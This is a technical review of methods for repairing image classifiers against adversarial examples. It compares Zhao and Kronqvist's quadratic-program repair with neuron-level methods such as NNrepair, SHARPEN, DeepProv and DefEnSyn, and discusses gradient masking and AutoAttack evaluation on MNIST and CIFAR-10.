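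The reply also depends on R(x) starting close to zero, which is rarely true. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the worst attack at ε = 0.1 turned a 7 with a score of 3 into a 1. But a perturbation drawn at random from the same ball typically shifts that score by only about 0.08. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, shows that the chance of a shift larger than 3 is below 10⁻⁹⁹, so R(x) is within 10⁻⁹⁹ of 1. A repair therefore has almost no room to raise R(x) for this image, even though the classifier gets it wrong under the worst attack.

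*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed much the same measure for deep networks, the share of allowed inputs on which a network fails. It noted that failures are typically so rare that plain random sampling would need an impractical number of samples to find any. The paper's method therefore samples perturbations, keeps the fraction that comes closest to fooling the network, makes varied copies of those, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time and needs 20 rounds to reach a failure, the failing share is about 10⁻²⁰.

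Computing R(x) exactly is impractical, as Zhao and Kronqvist say, but they could probably have estimated it for their small MNIST networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) classifies exactly counting a network's unsafe inputs as #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as deciding whether any unsafe input exists. It also gives a randomised method for bounding the unsafe share with a stated confidence. Zhao and Kronqvist measured success only under PGD and FGSM, so their experiments don't test their theoretical claim about volume.

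A high R(x) promises little against an attacker. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares the shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer with the distance at which random noise starts to change it. The second distance is only an upper bound on the first, so pushing it further out need not help in the worst case. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) puts a number on the gap. Take a classifier that is optimal when it may fail on a share κ of each ℓ∞ ball in n dimensions. Around an image that meets this standard, it is certain to resist every perturbation only up to

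ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

With κ = 1% and n = 784, that is about 0.5% of ε. For the MNIST budget of ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers changes of 0.0005 per pixel, or about an eighth of one brightness step.

Volume is a sensible measure when the perturbations come from noise or wear rather than an opponent. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues make it an explicit goal by training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points at withstanding 99% of the perturbations in each ball, and it needed considerably less computation than adversarial training. But this goal is also easier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes problems in which robustness to most perturbations takes no more data than ordinary learning, while worst-case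 robustness can take arbitrarily more. Evidence that a few images are enough for robustness to most perturbations would therefore not show that they are enough for worst-case robustness.

The reply is not a proof, even for volume. Correcting a region around each repair image raises R(x) only if the rest of the ball gets no worse, and the adversary-correction problem has no condition on the rest of the ball.

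Accuracy under new PGD attacks rose by tens of percentage points on MNIST after repairs with as few as ten images. The covering argument can't explain this gain, because the safe balls around those images contain almost none of the perturbed test images. The repair must have changed the weights in a way that weakens attacks on many images at once, as it would if it shrank weights that every attack exploits. The size of this effect depends on how much adversarial perturbations have in common, and can be determined only by measuring accuracy on attacked test images.

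## What ten to fifty adversarial images achieved on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zhao and Kronqvist repaired three networks. Two of them classify MNIST digits and have two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. One has 40,908 weights and biases, and the other has 162,710. The third network, ResNet8, classifies CIFAR-10 images. It has 174,970 weights and biases, and shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. Zhao and Kronqvist repaired each network with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 adversarial images at each of three values of ω, the setting that protects the clean images. All 45 repairs raised accuracy under PGD.

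### Results on the test images

With ω = 0.2, the test accuracies were:

| Repair images | Small MNIST network, clean | Small MNIST network, PGD | Large MNIST network, clean | Large MNIST network, PGD | ResNet8, clean | ResNet8, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.81% | 3.74% | 98.55% | 4.02% | 82.79% | 30.50% |
| 10 | 97.68% | 43.56% | 98.46% | 45.73% | 82.20% | 36.36% |
| 20 | 97.51% | 55.55% | 98.54% | 49.84% | 81.92% | 42.19% |
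| 30 | 97.68% | 61.17% | 98.39% | 59.35% | 82.19% | 40.52% |
| 40 | 97.89% | 60.15% | 98.42% | 63.74% | 82.56% | 43.26% |
| 50 | 97.90% | 59.08% | 98.46% | 65.94% | 82.12% | 43.12% |

On the large MNIST network, repair with fifty images raised PGD accuracy by 62 points and FGSM accuracy from 15.67% to 74.77%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.09 points, or a net nine of the 10,000 test images. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's terms, the generalisation was very large and the drawdown very small. The first ten images, one per digit, produced two-thirds of the PGD gain, as one would expect if different attacks exploit many of the same weights.

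The CIFAR-10 gains were smaller. The best result was 43.86%, with 40 images and ω = 0, and clean accuracy fell by 0.61 points. With 50 images the score was 43.50%, a difference of 36 test images, which could easily be chance, so there may be no real peak at 40. Zhao and Kronqvist first attributed the peak to their limit of 20 rounds, since a larger repair set adds conditions and needs more rounds to satisfy them.

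The setting ω mattered more on MNIST than Zhao and Kronqvist suggest in their summary. With 50 images, the small network's PGD accuracy was 62.39% at ω = 0 but only 45.90% at ω = 0.4. Repair also raised the loss on the clean training images for all 30 MNIST networks, a change that clean accuracy doesn't show. None of them therefore met the original condition that this loss must not rise. With 50 images and ω = 0.2, the large network's loss rose by 47%, from 0.0197 to 0.0290.

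Zhao and Kronqvist don't explicitly say that they generated new attacks against each repaired network, and reusing attacks made against the old weights would have inflated the gains. Two details suggest that they did generate new ones. First, two rows for the large MNIST network with ten images agree on loss, clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy but differ by 0.14 points under PGD, as if the same network had been attacked twice from different random starting points. Second, networks trained separately as a baseline scored as badly under PGD as the originals, and attacks made against another network would probably have lowered their accuracy less.

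### Adding the same number of images to ordinary training

An obvious alternative is to put the adversarial images into the training set and train as usual. Zhao and Kronqvist tried this with 50 images. The PGD accuracies, with the ω = 0.2 repair for comparison, were:

| Network | Ordinary training | 50 images added to training | Repair with 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 3.74% | 3.36% | 59.08% |
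| Large MNIST network | 4.02% | 5.53% | 65.94% |
| ResNet8 | 30.50% | 33.00% | 43.12% |

Kronqvist had predicted this in the 2024 lecture, arguing that 10 to 50 images are too few to matter beside 60,000. Fifty images make up 0.08% of the enlarged MNIST training set, so a network can reach a very low average loss while misclassifying all of them. The repair requires the network to classify each of them correctly, so low loss on the other 60,000 can't make up for an error.

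This baseline is easy to beat, though. A stronger baseline would continue training the finished network on batches in which, say, half the images come from the repair set. It might do badly, since fine-tuning on ten foggy digits lowered the clean accuracy of Sotoudeh and Thakur's classifier by 56 points. But without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the quadratic programs and how much from giving the 50 images more weight.

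The baseline ResNet8 had a clean accuracy of 75.54% with the 50 extra images, about seven points lower than without them. Fifty images in 50,050 could hardly do that much harm. A more likely cause is that ten passes of training produce quite different networks from one run to the next. Zhao and Kronqvist report no error bars, and every repair of a given design starts from the same trained network. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about half a point, far too small to explain the 62-point gain. The variation between starting networks could be much larger, and it matters most for the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10.

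Zhao and Kronqvist didn't compare their worst-misclassified adversarial images with randomly chosen ones. If random ones work nearly as well, the method would suit cases where adversarial examples are scarce, such as when they are found by mixed-integer programming. If only the worst ones work, the method requires finding thousands of adversarial images to select fifty.

### Run times

Zhao and Kronqvist ran everything on a MacBook Pro with a ten-core processor. The times below are for 10 and 50 repair images.

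| Network | Total time, 10 images | Total time, 50 images | Part spent on the quadratic programs, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 44 minutes | 3.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Large MNIST network | 2.1 hours | 9.0 hours | 5.8 hours |
| ResNet8 | 18.8 hours | 29.8 hours | 9.4 hours |

The quadratic programs grow quickly as cuts accumulate. For ResNet8 with 50 images, the first took 16 seconds to solve and the twentieth took 69 minutes. But measuring the clean training loss of the candidate networks took most of ResNet8's time. Each measurement covers all 50,000 training images and took about 276 seconds, so 200 candidates need about 15 hours. Zhao and Kronqvist say that running the candidates in parallel could be perhaps ten times faster, but that they wanted only a proof of concept.

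So the method uses fewer adversarial images but, in this form, may not use less computation. By a common rule of thumb, computing a gradient takes three times as long as measuring a loss. One pass of adversarial training with the same 3-step attack needs four gradients per image, three for the attack and one for the update, so it would take about 55 minutes on the same laptop. That would allow 32 passes in 29.8 hours, compared with the ten passes in ResNet8's original training. Zhao and Kronqvist didn't run adversarial training on any of their networks, so we don't know which method achieves more in the same computing time.

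### Why the unrepaired CIFAR-10 network scored 30.50%

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network should have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. The one that Mądry and colleagues tested kept only 3.5% under 20-step PGD. ResNet8 kept 30.50% before any repair, so the test was much easier than usual.

This is partly because the attack takes only three steps. If it starts at a random point within the budget, as Mądry and colleagues' attack does, some pixel values start at one end of the allowed range and have to move toward the other. A value that starts 8/255 below the original and rises by 3/255 at each step ends only 1/255 above it.

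The attack may also have had a budget of only 1.6 brightness levels instead of 8, if it ran on normalised pixel values. Zhao and Kronqvist list normalisation with random cropping and flipping, which programs usually apply as they load the images, so an attack on the loaded images would have had the smaller budget. If the network normalised the images itself, or the code rescaled the budget, the budget was the full 8 levels.

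The scores before repair are roughly consistent with a small budget. ResNet8 scored 33.39% under FGSM and 30.50% under PGD, a gap of about three points. PGD's extra steps add little within a small budget, but at the full 8/255 they usually do far more damage to an undefended network. A short PGD attack from a random starting point would also narrow the gap, so the budget may have been shrunk by mistake, but these scores don't establish that.

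Either way, the repaired network's 43.86% can't be compared directly with published CIFAR-10 results. Ordinary networks start near zero on RobustBench's test but at 30.50% on this one, so the similar 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training doesn't mean that 40 images made this small network equally robust. If the budget was really 1.6 levels, the result is modest, since plain FGSM training reached 74.72% against AutoAttack with a budget of 2 levels in the 2025 study of catastrophic overfitting.

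The MNIST results don't have this problem, because the only preprocessing listed is scaling the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The unrepaired networks' 4% is about what one would expect from an undefended classifier.

### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD use the gradient to find a harmful perturbation. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradient stops pointing towards such perturbations even though they still exist. The attack fails and the measured robust accuracy rises, but the network is no safer against an attacker who searches in another way.

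The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three kinds of defence that necessarily cause gradient masking. Some include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Some add randomness, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Others run the network many times in a row, which makes the gradient explode or vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects.

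Large logits alone can also cause masking, as Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The 7 with a logit of 4.1 for the correct class and 3.9 for "1" has a small margin, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change the label of any picture, so exactly the same perturbations fool the network. But the margin is now 200, which makes the probability of "1" about 10⁻⁸⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so PGD doesn't move.

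A published CIFAR-10 defence had this flaw. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a strong version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss. The same kind of attack reduced its accuracy to 41.16% when it used a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

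Gradient masking is less likely in Zhao and Kronqvist's repairs than in FGSM training, because the repair set is fixed. Distorting the gradient does not make the network classify an existing image correctly, and the algorithm does not use PGD accuracy to choose the final network. Any masking would be a side effect, for example of larger logits.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid tuning an attack by hand for each new defence. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

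1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps and chooses its own step size, starting at twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best image so far.
2. Targeted Auto-PGD aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that large logits can't flatten.
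3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, much as DeepFool does, again for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, so masked gradients have no effect on it.

In its basic form, the loss for targeted Auto-PGD is

DLR = −(logit margin) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the third-largest logit for the 7 is 1.1, the loss is −0.2/3.0, or about −0.067. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 gives −200/3,000, which is the same number. The attack succeeds once the loss rises above zero. The targeted version uses the margin over one chosen wrong class and a slightly different denominator.

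Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

Individual attacks sometimes failed completely. On one CIFAR-10 network, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with a reported 52.4%. Another network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but fell to 0% under the targeted version.

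AutoAttack remains a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 images per network and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. A thousand images would have been enough for Zhao and Kronqvist, since the sampling error at that size is under two percentage points. AutoAttack works on pixel values between 0 and 1, so using it in the standard way would have removed the doubt about the CIFAR-10 budget.

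### Checks on the repaired networks

Even without AutoAttack, a few simple tests can expose a false gain. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a long checklist, drawn from defences that other researchers later broke. One basic check is that an attack with many steps should do more damage than a single-step attack. Zhao and Kronqvist's published figures are enough to run this check.

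PGD takes several steps, so it should lower accuracy more than single-step FGSM. It did for the MNIST networks. After the 50-image repair with ω = 0.2, the large one scored 74.77% under FGSM and 65.94% under PGD. PGD also lowered ResNet8's accuracy more than FGSM before repair and after the ten-image repairs, but not after any of the 12 repairs with 20 or more images. The ResNet8 with the best PGD result scored 43.86% under 3-step PGD and 42.35% under FGSM.

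That could be a sign of masking. The shortness of the PGD attack may also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because PGD was the stronger attack on the same network before repair. Perhaps the repair made ResNet8 particularly resistant to the attack used to generate its repair images. Even for the two attacks that Zhao and Kronqvist ran, 43.86% overestimates robust accuracy. An image counts as robust only if it survives both attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 42.35%.

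The checklist also warns against testing a defence only with the attack used in training, because the network may have adapted to that attack in particular. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) gives an early example. A network trained on one algorithm's adversarial examples did not learn to resist those found by a second algorithm. Training on the second algorithm's examples taught a network to resist both. Zhao and Kronqvist used the same PGD settings to make the repair images and to test the repaired networks. Their only other attack was FGSM, which is close to a one-step version of PGD.

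Several more checks would be cheap to run on the repaired networks:

- Double the number of PGD steps. If accuracy falls, the original attack stopped too early. This is the most urgent check for ResNet8.
- Raise the budget in stages. Accuracy should keep falling and eventually reach the level of guessing. On MNIST this would also show how the repair holds up at 0.3, the more common budget.
- Run an attack that uses no gradients. If it fools images that PGD could not, the gradients are probably masked.
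- Attack the unrepaired network and show the results to the repaired one. These borrowed images should do less damage than a direct attack.

A proof would be better still, but even the small MNIST network has about 2,400 hidden neurons, which is too many for the simplest of Kronqvist's mixed-integer encodings.

A defence called Sabre also failed the one-step check and was later broken. Iterative attacks did not beat single-step ones in its developers' tests, and they offered an explanation for this. They also ruled out gradient-free attacks as outside their threat model and left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke the defence by fixing one line of its code.

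Passing the checks doesn't prove much either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined five warning signs that researchers had started to treat as a complete test for masking. They found that a defence that adds random noise to the network can show none of these signs even when its apparent robustness comes from masked gradients. Zhao and Kronqvist's networks contain no randomness, but the same caution applies to the MNIST result, which has passed only one check.

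Croce and Hein's tests give some idea of how far that result might fall. They ran AutoAttack on nine MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3. For eight of them, accuracy was 1 to 7 points lower than the original papers had reported, mostly because of Square Attack. A similar drop would leave the repaired network's 65.94% at around 60%, which would still be a very large gain from 50 images. AutoAttack reduced the ninth network's accuracy from a reported 64.25% to zero.

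A loss as large as the one in the ninth case seems unlikely here. The 50-step attack had ample room within a budget of 0.1, it did more damage than FGSM, and nothing in the repair rewarded hiding gradients. The MNIST gain is therefore probably real, though somewhat overstated. It is also well short of what adversarial training achieves. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 88.50% accuracy against AutoAttack at three times the budget, although it was larger and needed new adversarial examples throughout training.

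Nobody appears to have published a replication in 2025 or 2026, or an AutoAttack result for the repaired networks. The revised version of the paper added the baseline and the finite-set theorem but kept the same repair results. On a staff page at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Zhao describes the robustness work as recently completed and lists the European energy market as the current subject.

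## Repairs that change only a few weights or neurons

Zhao and Kronqvist's method can change every weight in the MNIST networks, but other methods change only the parts of a network that seem to cause its errors. They start with fault localisation, a term from software debugging that here means ranking weights or neurons by how closely they are linked to wrong answers. They then give new values to only the top-ranked ones. A constraint solver or random search that can't handle tens of thousands of unknowns may well handle 50, and changing so little of the network should do less harm to clean accuracy.

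Changing only a few weights or neurons works best if the fault is confined to a small part of the network. This is probably true of a backdoor, which comes from poisoned training images and makes a network answer "7", for example, whenever a small white square appears in the corner. A few neurons that respond to the square may cause the error. An adversarial perturbation may involve much more of the network if it works by adding up hundreds of tiny effects.

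### Solving for five weights per class

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, treat repair as a set of inequalities for a solver. Their simpler version changes only the last layer, which has one neuron per class. For each connection into a class's neuron, it computes

score = average of |a·w| over failing images − average of |a·w| over passing images,

where w is the connection's weight and a is the activation it carries. A high score means that the connection carries a stronger signal when the network is wrong. NNrepair keeps the five highest-scoring connections for each class.

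It then runs each image through the network, using ordinary numbers for everything except those five weights. It writes each of these weights as w + δ, with a separate unknown δ for each. This is a form of symbolic execution. Because all the other values are known, the class's logit becomes a linear expression in the δs.

In a toy example from the paper, an image of class 1 gets a logit of 5.905 for class 0 and 5.625 for class 1. The top-ranked connection into class 1 carries an activation of 3.2. Adding δ to its weight raises the class 1 logit by 3.2δ, so the repair needs

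5.625 + 3.2δ > 5.905,

or δ > 0.0875. NNrepair picks 0.1. For a real network, a solver called Z3 looks for δs that satisfy the inequalities for all the failing and passing images at once.

NNrepair solves this problem separately for each class, using five failing images and five passing ones, and in some runs clean images as well. Each solution gives an "expert" network for that class. The developer can combine the experts by voting or write all their changes into one network. Writing the changes into one network worked best against adversarial images on MNIST. That repair used 50 failing images across the ten classes and changed at most 50 weights.

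Accuracy on FGSM images with ε = 0.05 rose by 10.40 points to 38.77%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.14 points to 94.73%. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain is 0.34 points in the main results and 1.80 points in the appendix. Both are tiny, and Usman and colleagues describe the adversarial gains on larger models as not very significant.

Even the 10.40-point figure may be too high. Usman and colleagues made the FGSM test images once, before the repair, so they didn't measure how the repaired network performs under a new attack. They also tried several ways of combining the experts and reported the one that did best on the test images.

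The solver often found that no solution existed when the method used more images or weights, but the repair might not improve the network if it used fewer. Zhao and Kronqvist's algorithm avoids this problem by accepting a network that meets most of its conditions approximately.

NNrepair can also change a hidden layer. Hidden neurons have no labelled correct output, so Usman and colleagues look for on/off patterns instead. If neuron 2 is usually off and neuron 3 is usually on when the network correctly recognises a 7, the repair tries to produce the same pattern for a 7 that the network gets wrong. It adjusts the top tenth of the connections into the neurons that differ from the pattern. There were between one and ten such neurons. On MNIST, this raised accuracy on the FGSM images by only 3.87 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.15 points.

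### Searching for new weights

Arachne, by Sohn, Kang and Yoo, replaces the solver with a search that picks out suspect weights leading to the final layer and tries new values for them. Usman and colleagues describe the search as particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate sets of values at once, each towards its own best earlier position and the best position reached by any candidate. More recent papers describe it as differential evolution, which makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. Both methods need only a score for each candidate, so they can return a repair that corrects most of the failing images but not all.

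Arachne is meant to fix ordinary mistakes, such as labeling a cat as a dog. When Usman and colleagues reviewed it, its developers had demonstrated only that it improved accuracy on a particular label, so it is more a precursor to the adversarial repairs below than evidence that they work. CARE, a related method, has undergone adversarial tests. It estimates each neuron's causal effect on the wrong answers and adjusts the neurons with the largest effects, using particle swarm optimization.

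The newest method of this kind is SHARPEN, which *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses against backdoors, adversarial examples and unfair predictions. SHARPEN ranks neurons by their Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount they add to a team's winnings, over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the players are neurons and the winnings are the network's score for a chosen class. Computing the exact values would take far too long, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which approximates them with one backward pass through the network.

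To repair a backdoor, SHARPEN compares each neuron's value in the poisoned network with its value in a clean copy from before the attack. It ranks the layers by their average difference, then picks the neurons that differ most within the highest-ranked layers. With adversarial examples there is no clean copy, so the general method compares images that cause errors with benign ones, but the paper describes only the backdoor version in detail.

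The repair uses CMA-ES, a search that draws random weight changes from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and shifts and stretches the distribution towards the better ones. The distribution can then favour, for example, raising two weights together. The ranking rewards fewer errors and penalises lost accuracy, large weight changes and unusual internal activity.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the repair cut the success rate of an FGSM attack from 80% to about 4%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On a traffic-sign network, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to about 0.1%. When Sun and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 repair on randomly chosen neurons, the success rate fell by less than 1% of its original value, compared with 95% for the top-ranked neurons. This is strong evidence that the ranking finds neurons that matter for this attack.

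But the attack was designed only to make the CIFAR-10 network classify images as airplanes, and the success rate counts only images classified that way. A cat misclassified as an airplane before the repair and as a truck afterward therefore counts as repaired. Sun and colleagues also split one collection of adversarial images into a repair set and a test set, so the test again used attacks made before the repair. They don't give the size of the adversarial repair set, though they used 1,000 images to repair backdoors.

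### Correcting the activity instead of the weights

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) changes a network's internal activity while it classifies an image, without changing its weights. For each image, it records a graph of which neurons are active, how strongly, and through which connections. A second network, trained to distinguish the graphs of adversarial images from those of clean ones, does so with 99% accuracy. DeepProv then checks which neurons and connections the second network relied on.

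If a neuron is active only on adversarial images, DeepProv sets its output to zero. For other suspect neurons, it moves the output towards a typical value for clean images. In the experiments, moving it all the way to that value worked best. DeepProv tests each change separately, discards those that lower clean accuracy more than they raise accuracy under attack, and applies the rest from best to worst.

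The headline result is for an MNIST network, where changes to one layer raised accuracy under PGD from 3.50% to 65.80%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. However, the layer in question, "layer 0", is the flattened image itself, so the "neurons" are its 784 pixels. The same procedure did much less in the hidden layers:

| Layer changed | Accuracy under PGD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50% | 97.70% |
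| The 784 input pixels | 65.80% | 97.60% |
| First hidden layer, 350 neurons | 4.40% | 94.10% |
| Second hidden layer, 50 neurons | 11.70% | 94.30% |

MNIST's black borders probably explain much of the large gain. Pixels near the edge are black in almost every clean digit, so they are "active" only when an attacker brightens them. Setting them back to zero removes part of the perturbation and barely changes clean digits. Mądry and colleagues' network similarly learned to ignore faint pixels, and both methods would be equally hard to use on colour photographs.

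DeepProv also raised a CIFAR-10 ResNet18's accuracy under PGD from 3.14% to 63.29%, with a loss of 3.27 points on clean images. In this case the changes were to internal layers, but Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector and applied the changes only to images it flagged as adversarial. An attacker who can also fool the detector gets the unrepaired network. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 3.30% to 36.33%.

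Two oddities in the MNIST results make me cautious about all these figures. After a repair based on FGSM images, the network was 73.10% accurate under FGSM and 73.84% accurate under PGD, although PGD should do more damage. This could happen if the test images came from attacks on the original network, and Ben Hmida and colleagues don't specify whether they attacked the repaired one. Before any repair, the network kept 40.56% accuracy under Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components, but only 3.50% under ordinary PGD, even though Auto-PGD is normally at least as strong. The attacks may have had different budgets, since the paper gives only an upper limit of 0.3.

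The number of failing images is also missing, so DeepProv can't say much about whether a few dozen are enough.

### Short programs inside the network

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, insert a short program just before the last layer. By that point the network has reduced the image to between 256 and 512 numbers, or features, and the program overwrites a few of them. One program that their tool, DefEnSyn, wrote for a CIFAR-10 network has three instructions:

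v₃ = v₁₀₀ + 3.267

v₁₃₆ = v₂ / v₅₁

v₁₂₁ = −3.761

Many features carry overlapping information. For example, if features 3 and 100 usually rise and fall together, and an attack badly distorts feature 3 but barely changes feature 100, the network can use feature 100 instead.

DefEnSyn tries a million random one-instruction programs, without a separate localisation step, and scores each by how many clean and attacked training images the network then classifies correctly. Each feature's average score determines how often the search uses it in two-instruction programs, and the search continues this way up to ten instructions. The search is fairly quick because DefEnSyn stores each image's features and reruns only the program and the last layer. By default it uses 750 training images, each in a clean and an attacked version.

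The method keeps the 30 best programs that overwrite different sets of features, and the network picks one at random each time it classifies an image. This raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, an ImageNet classifier, from 7.69% to 77.38% against Square Attack, which sees only the network's outputs, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 points. The search took an hour, while adversarial training took 49 hours, reached 51.97% and lost 13.6 points on clean images.

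DefEnSyn also needs few images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 60.30% accuracy under Square at 8/255, repair with ten training images raised that accuracy by almost 20 points and lowered clean accuracy by three points. With 50 images, the gain was about two points larger, and clean accuracy fell by only one point. At first glance, this is the best evidence in this group for repairing a network with 10 to 50 images.

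Most of the gain seems to come from the random choice, though. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used a single program on two ImageNet classifiers, robust accuracy did not increase at all. Another experiment, on ResNet18 at 4/255, separates the effects of randomness and search:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 5.21% |
| A new random program for every query | 27.09% | 26.21% |
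| 30 programs, suspect features not learned | 69.90% | 59.79% |
| 30 programs, suspect features learned | 70.83% | 65.00% |

Completely random programs ruin the classifier's accuracy, but the Square attack then lowers it almost no further. So randomness blocks the attack, and the search mainly keeps the classifier accurate. Learning which features to use adds about five points.

Square is particularly easy to disrupt by switching programs between queries, because it keeps a random change whenever the correct class's lead shrinks, and the switch alone may shrink it. An attacker could average the scores from many queries of each image or, with access to the network, attack all 30 programs together. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen ran the standard attack, which does neither, so I would not treat 77.38% as the network's real robustness until someone tries a stronger attack.

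### Do neuron-level repairs work only on backdoors?

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADVREPAIR* that neuron-level repairs based on a few samples work well for backdoors but poorly for adversarial attacks. Every image with a backdoor trigger sets off the same fault, but adversarial attacks on different images exploit different dense mixtures of features, so a weight change that corrects one may not help with another. Their method leaves the network intact and adds small patch networks, trained with a verifier to give provable repairs.

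Their evidence includes tests on MNIST in which they gave CARE between 50 and 1,000 PGD images to repair. It corrected at most 18% of them on two fully connected networks, and none on a convolutional network with ε = 0.05. Because these were the same images CARE used for the repair, the failure was not one of generalisation.

Sun and colleagues got very different results with the same method. CARE reduced the success rate of FGSM by 90% on CIFAR-10 and by 96% on traffic signs. Running time may explain part of the difference. CARE ran for less than a minute in Chi and colleagues' MNIST tests, but for over eight minutes when Sun and colleagues used it on backdoors in a similar CIFAR-10 network. I suspect the attacks matter more, though. Chi and colleagues required the network to label PGD images correctly, while Sun and colleagues only required it to stop classifying images as "airplane". An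 attack that always pushes towards one label is much like a backdoor, so changing a few neurons may be enough to stop it.

The later results therefore answer the objection less well than their size suggests:

| Method and network | Attack in the test | Result | New attack on the repaired network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProv, MNIST | PGD, ε at most 0.3 | Accuracy 3.50% → 65.80%, by changing pixels | Not stated |
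| DefEnSyn, CIFAR-10 | Square, 8/255 | Accuracy 60.30% → 83.55%, with random choice of program | Yes |
| SHARPEN, CIFAR-10 | FGSM towards "airplane", ε = 0.01 and 0.05 | Attack success 80% → about 4% | No |

None of these is a test of a fixed, neuron-level repair against new, untargeted PGD attacks, which is roughly what Zhao and Kronqvist ran.

NNrepair and DefEnSyn both worked better against backdoors than against adversarial examples. On MNIST, NNrepair raised accuracy by 45.56 points for a poisoned network and by 10.40 points on FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 3.77 points for the backdoor and at most 1.80 on FGSM images. A single DefEnSyn program raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on images with the trigger from 15.89% to 43.06%, but single programs gave no protection against the Square attack on ImageNet. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the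 results match what Chi and colleagues' argument predicts.

The argument doesn't separate the effect of using few images from the effect of changing few neurons, though. Zhao and Kronqvist also used only 50 images, but they let all the weights change, and their larger MNIST network gained 62 points under PGD at twice NNrepair's FGSM budget. So I think the small number of neurons is the more serious restriction, at least on MNIST. If an attack adds up small effects from across the network, a repair may need to make small changes throughout it.

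### Comparisons with fine-tuning

A repair method that needs fault localisation and a special solver should have to beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same repair set. Usman and colleagues acknowledge that NNrepair needs more comparison with retraining and fine-tuning. They compared it with MODE, which retrains a network on images chosen to address its weaknesses. On ordinary MNIST accuracy, MODE gained 0.37 points on a weaker network and lost 0.40 on a stronger one, while NNrepair gained 0.20 and 0.02 points respectively. These results are close, and the comparison didn't measure accuracy under attack.

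In *AIREPAIR*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2022) built a platform that runs different repair tools on the same networks, and found no single best tool. On three CIFAR-100 networks that started below 50% accuracy, a retraining method called DeepRepair raised accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points, and a weight-adjusting method called Apricot raised it by 9 to 14. On three CIFAR-10 networks that started above 90%, Apricot lowered accuracy on all three and DeepRepair lowered it on two. Both tools therefore helped most when the starting accuracy was low. But the study didn't measure accuracy under adversarial attack or include any of the methods described above.

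Sun and colleagues compared SHARPEN with IR, which finds influential neurons and then adjusts them by gradient descent, much like fine-tuning restricted to a few neurons. On CIFAR-10, IR reduced the success of the "airplane" attack by 99.9%, but clean accuracy fell by 14.4%. SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 95%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.7%. PIAT, an adversarial training method, reduced the attack's success by 82% without any loss of clean accuracy. So on this narrow test, SHARPEN's added complexity does seem to give a better balance between stopping the attack and preserving clean accuracy.

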